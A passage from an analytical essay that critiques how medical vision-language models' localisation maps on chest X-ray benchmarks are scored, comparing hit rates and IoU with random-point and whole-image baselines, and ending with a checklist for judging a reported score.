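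BioMedCLIP does worse than a random point on pneumonia and infiltration, even though their boxes are almost as large, which suggests that size isn't the main reason. It also hits far fewer effusions than a random point. A map that usually peaks in one place would produce this pattern, because it would often hit targets that always cover that place and almost never hit targets that usually lie elsewhere. However, pneumonia and infiltration have vaguer edges than a heart, so the result counts against size alone, not visibility in general.

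Results from other collections are harder to reconcile with a fixed location. BioMedCLIP hit only 13.95% of enlarged hearts on CheXlocalize and 7.90% on VinDr-CXR. A map that always peaked over the heart should have kept hitting it. CARZero hit 86.63% and 76.30% of the same hearts, so they are not especially hard to find. Differences in framing or in how annotators drew the targets might explain part of BioMedCLIP's drop. Neither a fixed location nor an understanding of the word "cardiomegaly" fits all the results, so the 42.47% shouldn't count as evidence that BioMedCLIP understands the word.

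The VinDr-CXR scores need extra caution because the seven models may not have been tested on exactly the same set of images. For enlarged hearts, the percentages of four models fit a total of 270 images, while those of BioMedCLIP and two others fit 291 (calculated).

Visibility is a more convincing explanation for the nodules. Luo and colleagues ran the models on 224 by 224 pixel images unless noted otherwise, and at that size an average nodule box is only about 16 pixels wide. Wollek and colleagues trained classifiers at several resolutions and turned their Grad-CAM maps into boxes, counting a detection as correct if its IoU with the target was at least 0.1. At 256 by 256 pixels, the maps located none of the nodules, but at 1,024 by 1,024 they located 61.1%.

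For enlarged hearts, the higher resolution instead reduced localisation accuracy from 96.4% to 53.6%. The classifier recognised the condition equally well at both resolutions, but the sharper maps covered only part of the heart. The low IoU threshold also favours broad maps. A box covering the whole image would meet the threshold for an average enlarged heart, which fills 17.6% of the image, but not for an average nodule, which fills 0.5%.

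Small findings are also difficult for people to localise, though less so than for the maps. In CheXlocalize, one group of radiologists outlined the findings and another marked a single point on each. Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29% lower than the second group's. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 66%, and Grad-CAM's overlap scores improved as findings became larger. The radiologists' scores also give a more realistic ceiling for IoU, since their mean was 0.72 even on enlarged hearts, where they agreed most.

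CARZero hit 99.32% of enlarged hearts and only 24.05% of nodules, but the nodule score is better evidence that it uses the image. A well-chosen fixed point might also hit most enlarged hearts. Nodules are small and appear in different parts of the lungs, so no fixed point could hit many of them, and CARZero's score on them is about 46 times the rate for a random point (calculated).

Hitting nodules doesn't show that CARZero uses the text, since a model that detects any abnormality, whatever the prompt, could also hit them. A direct test would use a single X-ray showing both an enlarged heart and a nodule, and change the prompt from the heart to the nodule. For BioMedCLIP, the same test would show whether the map's highest pixel stays near the heart when the prompt changes.

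The IoU results in *XBENCH* also hide a baseline, the score for marking the whole image. Luo and colleagues tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result. A cut-off of 0 keeps the entire image, so a poor map can still get the whole-image score. On a set of pneumonia X-rays, CLIP and BioMedCLIP have different hit rates (7.39% and 12.64%) but the same IoU (11.97%) and Dice (20.20%). Their IoU is also identical (1.64%) on a set of pneumothorax X-rays. The simplest explanation is that the best cut-off kept the whole image for both models, in which case these IoU scores would be the average share of the image that the targets cover.

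CARZero's IoU of 36.45% on pneumonia gives a corrected score of 0.28 (calculated) when measured from the baseline of 11.97%. MAVL, another model in the comparison, gets 11.94%, which is no better than the baseline. But MAVL hit the target in 29.31% of cases, so its map contains some information about location that is lost even at the best cut-off.

Luo and colleagues conclude that current models rely too much on "global contextual priors" and have trouble with small lesions. They also report a strong relationship between classification and localisation across the seven models ($R^2$ = 0.92). This suggests that better models tend to produce better maps, but the comparison includes no fixed map or changed prompts, so it can't show how much of any one score comes from location, size or the text.

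### A checklist for a reported score

1. **Find the coverage.** If the paper doesn't report it, look for a method with a recall near 100%. Its IoU is an upper limit for a whole-image box.
2. **Look for a strong trivial baseline.** For chest X-rays, this means an outline or box of both lungs, scored on the same cases and with the same conversion to boxes.
3. **Check the cut-off.** Find out whether the researchers chose it on separate data, and whether a poor map could end up marking the whole image.
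4. **Compare drops as well as scores.** A fall in average precision on a subset means little if a text-blind map falls by the same proportion.
5. **Separate the findings by size and location.** Compare each hit rate with that of a random point, and be most cautious about organs that are always in the same place.
6. **Test whether the numbers fit together.** Precision sets a minimum for IoU at a fixed cut-off, and percentages can reveal that models were scored on different numbers of images.
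7. **Count the patients and the raters.** Look for confidence intervals that allow for several sentences per patient, and for more than one expert.
8. **Look for two sentences about one image.** The map should move when the sentence changes, and it should move to the new target.
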